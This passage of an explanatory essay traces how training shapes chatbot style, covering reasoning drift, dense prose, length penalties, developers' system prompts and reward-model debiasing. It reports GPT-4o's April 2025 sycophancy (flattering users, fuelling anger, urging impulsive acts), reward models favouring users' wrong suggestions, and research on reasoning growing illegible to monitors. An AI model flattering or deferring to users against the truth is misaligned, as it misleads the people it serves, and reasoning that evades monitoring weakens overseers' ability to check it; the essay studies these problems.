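| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

AIME scores fell by nearly 19 points after training on the rewritten examples, a drop Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training recovered the loss on AIME but not on the other two tests. Too much changed between the columns to attribute the remaining losses to readability. The researchers tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more during training without the reward. Adding the reward kept the language stable, with about the same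 mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

The last row fits the idea that polish comes from readers. The judge's preference for the model's answers rose by about 25 points with the rewritten examples and by about another 25 in the final stage, which added reward models for general preferences. The reinforcement learning in between, mostly on reasoning problems, added less than six points. R1-Zero may have started so low partly because the judge saw only what came after the reasoning, which for R1-Zero was just the final answer.

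R1's reward model for helpfulness also scored only that final part, to minimize interference with the reasoning. A reasoning model trained this way can therefore develop one style for its reasoning and another for the text meant for readers.

### How far can the language drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether a reward for correctness sets any limit on how strange the reasoning can become. They let $P$ stand for the reasoning and answers that people would write, and define a model's drift as its average divergence from $P$ over prompts:

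$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Drift can provably grow without limit while the reward keeps rising, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Under SFT, drift is limited because training ties the model to a fixed set of examples. The first proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible, and it leaves out the KL penalty. With that penalty, weighted by $\beta$, and a reward of 0 or 1, the exact solution to the training objective never makes any response less likely by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so drift can increase by at most $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$ that limit is 1,000, which is too loose to restrain drift much.

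Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that developers can't keep reasoning easy to monitor without losing performance. But their definition of drift includes the answers. People make mistakes, so a model that always answers correctly diverges from people even if its reasoning is easy to read. They acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that it still counts as a change in language. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy depends on unreadable reasoning, and DeepSeek's test of the language reward suggests that keeping to one language lowers accuracy only slightly.

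In their own experiments, language drifted more under checkable rewards than under SFT when the base model couldn't already do the task. Separate training runs from the same model and data also developed different ways of writing. If the reward had favoured one shorthand because it worked best, the runs would more likely have converged on it.

One often-cited piece of evidence for extreme drift is weaker than it first looked. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports that the reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before returning to coherent final answers. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company.

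GPT-4o graded R1's reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. In the repeat, the average score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. A fifth of the original samples had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5. R1's share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 per cent. A faulty installation therefore probably caused much of R1's gibberish. Jose has accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. The repeat covered only R1, so the results for the other models may still hold. Sullivan and Koller cite the original finding without the correction.

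*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes attempts to make reasoning less legible. Raising the sampling temperature during training worked best, but it also damaged the final answers, and its authors call this approach somewhat unrealistic.

### Dense prose in finished answers

Users also complain about text that models write for them to read. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of recent Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, only owners can merge.

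Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured how common such prose is. They tested nine recent models: four from the Claude family, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They also tested five small models: the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B.

The models wrote in three settings. In chat, 12 of them held one conversation on each of ten topics, such as getting a first dog, with another model playing the user. In coding, the nine recent models each looked for bugs in five real projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. For essays, all 14 models answered seven school assignments ten times each, for a total of 980 essays. In chat and coding, the researchers analysed only the last message of each turn, so the results concern text addressed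 to a person.

They looked for features that earlier research on reading had linked to difficulty. The examples here are invented.

| Feature | Example | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "a laminated apology" | "an apology that sounds prepared" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "The form the clerk lost was mine" | "The form that the clerk lost was mine" |
| Noun used as a verb | "Let's spreadsheet the costs" | "Let's put the costs in a spreadsheet" |
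| Three or more stacked nouns | "the ticket refund request form" | "the form for requesting a refund on a ticket" |
| Inanimate subject with a verb meant for people or animals | "The deadline ate our weekend" | "We worked all weekend to meet the deadline" |
| Long distance between related words | "The man who runs the shop by the station resigned" | "The man resigned. He runs the shop by the station" |

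The easier versions are longer in every row but the last, so a writer trying to save words would tend to choose the harder ones.

A model might use more stacked nouns only because it writes about more technical things. To control for content, Clark and colleagues machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording while roughly preserving the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the original used it where plainer wording was available.

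Rare word sequences became less common in all three settings for almost all of the nine recent models. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" largely followed the same pattern, while relative clauses with "that" became more common. Stacked nouns and long distances decreased in chat and coding but mostly not in essays. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression more than a single essay does.

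The translator would probably make any text more ordinary, including text by people. But text from the Llama models and the base and Instruct versions of Olmo changed much less under the same treatment, so the translator can't explain the whole effect. The result for "that" is less certain because Japanese relative clauses have no equivalent of the word, and the translator may just tend to add it.

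Compared with human writing, all nine recent models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects with such verbs. The human figures for these two features come only from 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. Experienced adult writers might use more unusual word pairs than students do. But the researchers didn't correct the students' spelling, and misspelled words create rare pairs, so the true gap in word sequences could be larger.

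Within the Olmo family, the effects on word sequences grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, and Think's were as large as those of the recent commercial models. Think had the most training in reasoning, so that training may have strengthened the effects. But Think was also trained to imitate over two million examples of other models' reasoning, and its reinforcement learning included tasks without a checkable answer. Because of a technical fault, it also ran with a different system prompt from the other models. RL-Zero, the version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, would be a cleaner test, but it wasn't among the 14 models.

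The newest Claude model, Claude Opus 5.5, reverses the trend. It scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings), and in eight of them the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons don't show why, but newer models evidently don't always write more densely than the ones before them.

### A charge for every token

Clark and colleagues think that models write densely because training for mathematics and code rewards results, while the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is limited and expensive. Their argument depends on that limit because a reward for correctness alone doesn't favour brevity, and R1-Zero's solutions grew longer under such a reward. Raters' preference for long answers also discourages compression.

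To see what pressure for brevity does to grammar, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to turn records of events into single sentences. Suppose a record lists a girl, the verb "show", her uncle and a map. "The girl showed her uncle a map" and "The girl showed a map to her uncle" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward for a sentence $y$ was

$$R(y) = c(y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

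Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $f$ does the same for the format, $|y|$ is the length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the charge per token. If a short version $s$ and a long version $l$ are both correct and differ by $\Delta$ tokens, the exact solution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

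At $\beta = 0.04$, the value used in the experiment, a one-token difference should shift an even split to 56/44 with a penalty of 0.01 per token, 68/32 with a penalty of 0.03, and 92/8 with a penalty of 0.1.

The model used the short versions more as the length penalty rose, and the shift was gradual with the KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, any length penalty made the model omit an optional "that" more than 98 per cent of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People sometimes keep the word, for example when what follows is hard to predict.

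Without a charge or a KL penalty, runs that differed only in their random seed ended anywhere from never using the short version to always using it. Both versions earned the same reward, and nothing kept the model at its original mixture of the two, so the outcome depended on chance.

The habit spread to similar constructions that the model hadn't seen in training, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but much less to unrelated ones. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without the KL penalty. The charge didn't change the model's use of the passive or of "in order to", and the model already preferred "all the" to "all of the" before training.

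The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when either wording counts as correct. To say that this explains the prose of commercial models, we would need to know that their developers penalize length, or apply some similar pressure, and that the effect extends from dropping "that" to stacking nouns and inventing verbs. The small model showed little sign of such a wide effect, especially with the KL penalty.

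### Testing whether a reader can follow

Clark and colleagues measured features linked to difficulty, but didn't test difficulty directly by asking people to read the texts. An earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did use human readers. The team trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with a reward for correctness and only a small KL penalty. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

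The researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the model's original solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate with solutions from later in its training. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and trained it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the large model for solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In its role as a helpful prover, those solutions had to be correct, and in its role as a sneaky prover, they had to be incorrect. Over several rounds, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution and got better at detecting the incorrect ones.

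By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original ones, and the model was substantially more accurate than at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Training became unstable with a verifier 10,000 times smaller, though the researchers couldn't rule out poor settings as the reason.

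This reward differs from an ordinary preference because the verifier has to judge the mathematics correctly. A persuasive tone helps only until the verifier learns to discount it. But the method needs problems with known answers, and the study covered only school mathematics and readers who had very little time.

Later researchers have tried to measure legibility more directly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), one measure of how usable the reasoning is comes from how well a weaker model can finish a solution when given the first part. Length, repetition and backtracking are measured separately. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether an outside checker can reach the same answer from the written steps, and concludes that rewarding correct results doesn't ensure this.

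*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. Reasoning that is easy to follow can get full marks for legibility even if it is confused or wrong. Coverage depends on whether all the necessary steps are there, so reasoning can get full marks for it even in a language the user can't read.

It also makes sense to measure the readability of finished answers separately, preferably by giving the text to readers and checking what they understood. "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" is grammatical, tidy and confident, so it would pass a test of those qualities even if readers couldn't understand it.

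## What developers ask for and what they did not intend

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to write sentences like "Merge is owner-gated". It asks for "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing" in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the 9 November system prompt for its apps. Yet Opus 5 was among the models whose dense prose Clark and colleagues measured. A developer can evidently dislike a habit its own model has, so we can't infer from a model's style what its developer wanted.

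### Three grades of intent

Developers *requested* a style feature if they asked for it in writing, for example in a guide for raters or a system prompt. They *accepted* it if they knew about it and released the model anyway. It was *unnoticed* if they found it only after release.

To show that developers asked for a feature, we would want a request that names it and is older than the model's habit. "Write clearly" isn't a request for bullet points, although a rater may take it as one. To show that developers accepted a feature, we would want a record of it from before the release, such as a test result or a tester's warning. A feature that developers didn't notice is typically discovered through user complaints and a later investigation. But companies keep most of their records private, so someone may have noticed it earlier without saying so in public.

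A feature can also go from unnoticed to knowingly accepted. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins without the company noticing. By November 2025 the company had counted the mentions and found the number unalarming, and after that it was accepting them.

### Instructions for raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and compare the model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the instructions for comparing answers. Under these instructions, answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and the first example of helpfulness is "Writing in clear language". Other examples include not giving "overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating information from the question.

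In borderline cases, the contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That question suggests a tone as well as a standard of quality, since people expect a customer assistant to be polite, orderly and well informed. The printed instructions don't mention lists, headings or bold type. The rating form had yes-or-no questions about problems such as harmful advice, but style affected the ratings mainly through a single score from 1 to 7 for overall quality.

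These instructions come from the final evaluation, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. During training, OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first. If helpfulness meant the same thing then, clear language was part of what they were told to prioritize in the comparisons used to train the model.

The contractors' own examples were short, with a median answer length of 18 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 39 for prompts from customers. OpenAI had also asked for brevity, yet Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the mistakes the finished model sometimes made. This habit more likely came from the comparisons than from the examples, because reward models easily learn to prefer longer answers.

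Meta gave similar guidance to the annotators who wrote examples for Llama 2. According to its 2023 report on the model, their answers had to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. Both companies asked for clarity, but a general word like "clear" leaves the details of style to the annotator.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Since May 2024 OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a more detailed description of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls it a formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

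OpenAI requested some of the familiar chat style in its Model Spec. The first version described a setting for conversations with people, in which the assistant would by default use Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions. In its summary of the 2025 version, OpenAI describes the default tone as warm, empathetic and helpful. It gives "clarity and usability" as the goal and mentions "neat bullet points" as one possible format, so it at least approved of lists.

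OpenAI also asked for qualities its models often lack. The defaults in *Introducing the Model Spec* include "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient". OpenAI wanted its models to be confident only when they are right. The 2024 text ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because it includes no numbers. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the model's best guess is right with probability $p$. A confident answer then scores $4p - 2$ points on average, and a hedged one scores half that, $2p - 1$. Confidence scores best when $p$ is above 50 per cent, silence scores best when it is below, and hedging is never the best choice. If a confident mistake loses 4 points instead of 2, hedging becomes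 the best choice between 50 and 75 per cent. A developer who wants a model to express doubt must therefore penalise confident mistakes heavily enough that hedging sometimes scores best.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the 2025 Model Spec with their levels of authority. "Don't be sycophantic" is a user-level rule, while "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the weakest level. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and describes OpenAI as still bringing its systems into closer alignment with it.

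### Anthropic's corrections

In a document it calls a constitution, Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. It asks Claude, in the January 2026 version, not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than Claude has. The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its apps give more detailed instructions on style.

In August 2024, Anthropic told Claude to avoid filler such as "Certainly!" and "Great!" (Willison, 2024). In 2025, it banned bullet points, numbered lists and excessive bold type from reports and explanations (Anthropic, *System prompts*). The prompt of 1 September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) bans "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words "come off as disingenuous". The November prompt for Opus 5 also bans asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y", and stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat".

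In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests that we can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) similarly treats changes between prompts as evidence about both the models and the products.

This doesn't work for every instruction. The September prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, connects it with a lawsuit by music publishers that had been in the news days before. But the obvious reason for the ban on "genuinely" is that the habit annoyed people, since Willison calls it a common complaint about Claude's style.

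The prompts can only partly correct what training has produced. Anthropic uses them in its own apps, but programmers who reach the models through its API (the interface for other people's software) get the habits without the corrections. Anthropic warns these customers in *Prompting Claude Opus 5* that the model's answers run longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. Lowering the setting for how much the model thinks doesn't reliably shorten them, so Anthropic advises customers to ask for brevity. The wording it suggests is almost the same as a passage in its own prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

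Anthropic writes that the previous model, Opus 4.8, fitted the length of an answer to how complex the task seemed, which usually meant short answers to simple questions. So answers became longer from one model to the next at a company that wants them short, which is strong evidence that the extra length was unintended. But Anthropic did notice it in its safety tests of Opus 5, where it found answers "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable" in some conversations about reducing harm. If those results came before the release, as seems likely, Anthropic accepted the length, perhaps in exchange for a model that finishes long tasks more thoroughly.

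Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, which is the change Anthropic asked for. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers customers a long instruction against bullet points and bold type, but advises them to remove or shorten it for Fable 5.1, where it can suppress structure that the content needs. Fable 5.1 has a different problem, which Anthropic's guide to the model addresses with advice on "writing density", including a suggested request to remove all mannered prose.

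### Style that comes from the prompt itself

Some of the habits may come from the instructions themselves. Anthropic advises customers that a prompt's style can influence the answer's, and that removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the output. Yet its November prompt for Opus 5 contains asides between em dashes, a device it tells Claude to avoid.

The prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample answer to a parent who wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner. In it, Claude recognises the hedgehog as Sonic, declines and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Fable 5.1 gave nearly the same reply, including the axolotl and the em dash. Because his request was identical to the example, we can't tell from the result how much the prompt affects other conversations.

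Under the same prompt, every word of an answer should "mean something different and additive". This is sensible advice against padding, but a model that followed it literally would also drop the small words that make a sentence easy to follow. As far as I can tell from the published advice, no one has tested whether this happens.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (dated 29 April by VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025), the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

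OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

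An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be a weighted sum of the main reward and the new one:

$$r = w_1\, r_{\mathrm{main}} + w_2\, r_{\mathrm{thumbs}}$$

Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a flattering answer loses 0.22 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.02. Under the exact solution from the section on optimisation, with $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of flattery fall to about an eightieth of their starting value in the first case and rise by half in the second. Changing only the weights can therefore make training encourage a habit it would otherwise suppress. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

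Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

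This update involved all three grades of intent. OpenAI asked for a more appealing personality, accepted a change of tone that its testers had noticed, and recognised the sycophancy only once the model was in general use.

On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to allow personality problems to block a launch even when the metrics were good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for users and a choice of default personalities. These measures didn't end the problems with tone, since one of the selectable personalities, Nerdy, was the source of the goblins.

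### The commercial explanation

A common explanation for chatbots' pleasant tone is that companies train them to please users so that users will return. OpenAI's account supports part of this. The company rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users liked, looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, and released the update because users approved of it. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, even a small effect on how often they returned would have mattered. Other developers have also tuned models for appeal, as Meta did with the conversational version of Llama 4 that it submitted to the Arena leaderboard.

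But none of this establishes that a pleasing style keeps users coming back. OpenAI doesn't explain what it means by "usage patterns", and its two posts give no figures from the A/B test. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but that may not be enough to bring them back. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

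That promise makes the commercial explanation harder to test, because long-term satisfaction is also good for business. A company that wanted to retain users might add flattery, then remove it when they complained. A better test would be to give randomly chosen users a more flattering or more polished version and compare how much they and other users still used the product months later. The companies could run this experiment, but OpenAI's posts don't report one.

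Anthropic's documents give mixed evidence about whether it wants Claude to prolong conversations. In its constitution, the company rejects technology that holds people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests. In its 2026 prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, it tells Claude not to "try to elicit another turn" from someone who is ready to stop. But according to a model-written summary that Willison published, Anthropic dropped some older rules when it wrote the Fable 5.1 prompt, including one against inviting people to continue the conversation. It may have wanted longer conversations, or the newer model may no longer have needed the rule.

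The commercial explanation doesn't explain some habits well, such as long answers and em dashes. Subscribers pay the same however long the answers are, and long answers cost more to produce. Long answers do bring in more money from customers who pay by the token, but Anthropic tells those customers how to get shorter ones. Em dashes seem unlikely to persuade anyone to renew a subscription.

### The case for clear answers

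Developers say they requested parts of this style because clear, orderly answers help people. Someone who has just burned a hand needs to know what to do first, and a numbered list is a good way to tell them. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic asks Claude to balance completeness against the reader's need to scan the answer quickly and find the most important part. It also says that lists and headings can make a personal conversation feel too formal, and that Claude should never use bullet points when it declines a request, because a refusal in ordinary sentences is gentler.

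This is a good defence of what developers wrote, but it doesn't cover everything their models do. Developers' requests usually come with a condition. Anthropic wants lists when the user asks for them or when the content has enough parts for a list to help, and OpenAI wants confidence when the answer is right. Judging whether the condition holds requires some understanding of the content, which is harder to reward than style. A model may therefore learn to write lists without learning when they help, and give numbered steps to someone who wanted sympathy.

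## Ways to separate style from substance in training

Ordinary preference data mix style with content, so researchers have tried to separate the two in the training data, in the reward model, in the choice of whose judgment the reward is based on, and in the finished model's output. Much of this work concerns length, the easiest style feature to measure.

### Changing the examples

One approach is to ask what a reward model would have chosen if only the length had been different. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, start with a pair in which the reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a short one, B. They generate versions of A shortened to B's length and versions of B lengthened to A's, keeping the meaning of each. If the ranking flips in more than half of the comparisons, they conclude that length decided the original choice, and they add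 a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also generate versions of an answer with the same length but worse content, such as missing details, and train the reward model to prefer the original.

Reward models trained on these pairs favoured long answers less, and chat models trained with them wrote more concisely. But no person checks whether B is better. The new label depends on which answer the reward model scores higher at equal length, so the model's other biases pass into the data. Shortening an answer may also remove its hedges or headings, but the method treats any remaining preference as one about content.

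Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, changed the data to keep tuned models from telling the same few stories. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found that larger base models write more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models write less varied ones. They split the probability of an answer into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

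Here $z$ is a short note on the content, such as its topic and characters. $R$ is the probability of choosing that content for the prompt $x$, and $Q$ is the probability of the answer $y$ given that choice. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Springer and colleagues wanted to change only $Q$, so they put a note before every document in pretraining. Their fine-tuning examples also contain notes, but the loss excludes the notes' tokens, so training doesn't directly make the topics in those examples more likely. The finished model writes a note and then an answer that fits it.

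In story-writing with 2.5-billion-parameter models, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in diversity between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. But developers have to annotate the pretraining data and train from scratch, so the method can't be applied to an existing model. It also preserves variety only in what the model writes about. The wording still comes from the fine-tuning examples, so stories with very different plots could sound alike.

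### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction to a reward model is to subtract a fixed amount for every token. In *ODIN* (2024), Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues instead gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). They trained the sum of the two to predict people's choices, and added a term that training tries to make as small as possible:

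$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is a correlation. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. The researchers then discarded the length head and used only the quality head for reinforcement learning. This removed nearly all of the reward's correlation with length. At the same answer length, the resulting chat models also scored better than those trained with a fixed penalty, as judged mostly by models.

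Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they take the average score of answers of similar length, and they subtract it. Suppose two answers have 400 and 1,600 characters and scores of 1.2 and 1.5. If answers of about those lengths average 0.8 and 1.4, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the shorter answer wins. (Arena's style control makes a comparable correction to people's votes.)

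Across 33 reward models, this correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. But the method assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average, so, like style control, it can penalise answers that are longer because they explain more.

The correction can also look better in a test than in use. It applies one bonus for each length, which can't suit every prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied it to five reward models. On a set of general requests, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But a reward model is used to compare answers to the *same* prompt. In those comparisons, the four strongest models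 favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one, whichever direction the original took. On school arithmetic, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and in the same four the correlation was stronger than before.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore let the prompt decide how much length should count. Their reward model has ODIN's two heads and a third that reads only the prompt and sets a weight $g(x)$:

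$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

They compared it with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN and with a method that balances the training data by length. In the table, an error is a pair for which the reward model disagreed with the human choice.

| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | Answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
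| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

ODIN and the balanced data removed the bias towards length but lost some accuracy, while the adaptive model kept its accuracy. GPT-4o rated the adaptive version's chat model better than the ordinary one in 37 per cent of comparisons and worse in 28 per cent. The figures for ODIN were 28 and 31 per cent.

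The two middle columns are weaker evidence than their names suggest. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the winning and losing answers, so "length-sensitive" may mean little more than that the longer answer won. A better sign that the weight adapts is that the adaptive model's reliance on length varied across four categories of questions, including baking and legal advice, in roughly the same way as people's did.

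### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected the reward model from the inside. A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the activation $h$, and then computes the reward from it. To find how one feature appears in these numbers, the researchers collected pairs of texts that differ only in that feature. For uncertainty, one version states the answer and the other begins by saying "I'm not entirely sure". They averaged the activations of each group and took the difference:

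$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} \rVert}$$

The result, called a linear probe, is the direction in which the activation tends to move when the feature is present. They then removed that direction from every activation:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes all of the activation $h$ along the feature's direction $p$. If the last step of the reward model is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, the reward changes by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. An answer therefore loses reward in proportion to both how strongly its activation shows the feature and how heavily the reward model weighted that feature.

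Researchers tested four strong recent reward models and one older one. To measure the effect of length, they used arithmetic problems with a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), a padded correct answer (477 words) and a wrong answer (184 words). The older model did no better than chance at choosing the ordinary correct answers over the wrong ones, but it often chose the padded ones. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between results for ordinary and padded answers in both cases.

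All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was the hedged one. After the researchers removed the uncertainty direction, the models scored plain wording higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on those they got wrong. The models evidently encoded some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedging had hidden.

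Each model also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and removing a direction reduced this bias in three of the models. This method probably works for length, hedging and position because each looks much the same whatever the question is about, so one direction captures most of it.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions whose answers the reward models had ranked correctly. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other losses. Agreeing with a correct suggestion and recognising a correct answer overlap in the activations, so removing one damages the other.

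The fifth bias was a preference for particular models' styles. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative. Training on such rewards could push a chat model towards another model's phrasing simply because it is familiar. The researchers argue that this preference can't be removed using a single direction, because it has many sources that vary with the prompt. They don't report trying this in their main text, so the claim is less certain than the result for agreement.

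Correcting for length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and correcting for uncertainty left it unchanged. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to arithmetic problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. But the corrections can also remove useful information. In another test, the reward models chose between labels of low, medium and high confidence. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which needed a weaker setting.

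### Learning from writers' edits

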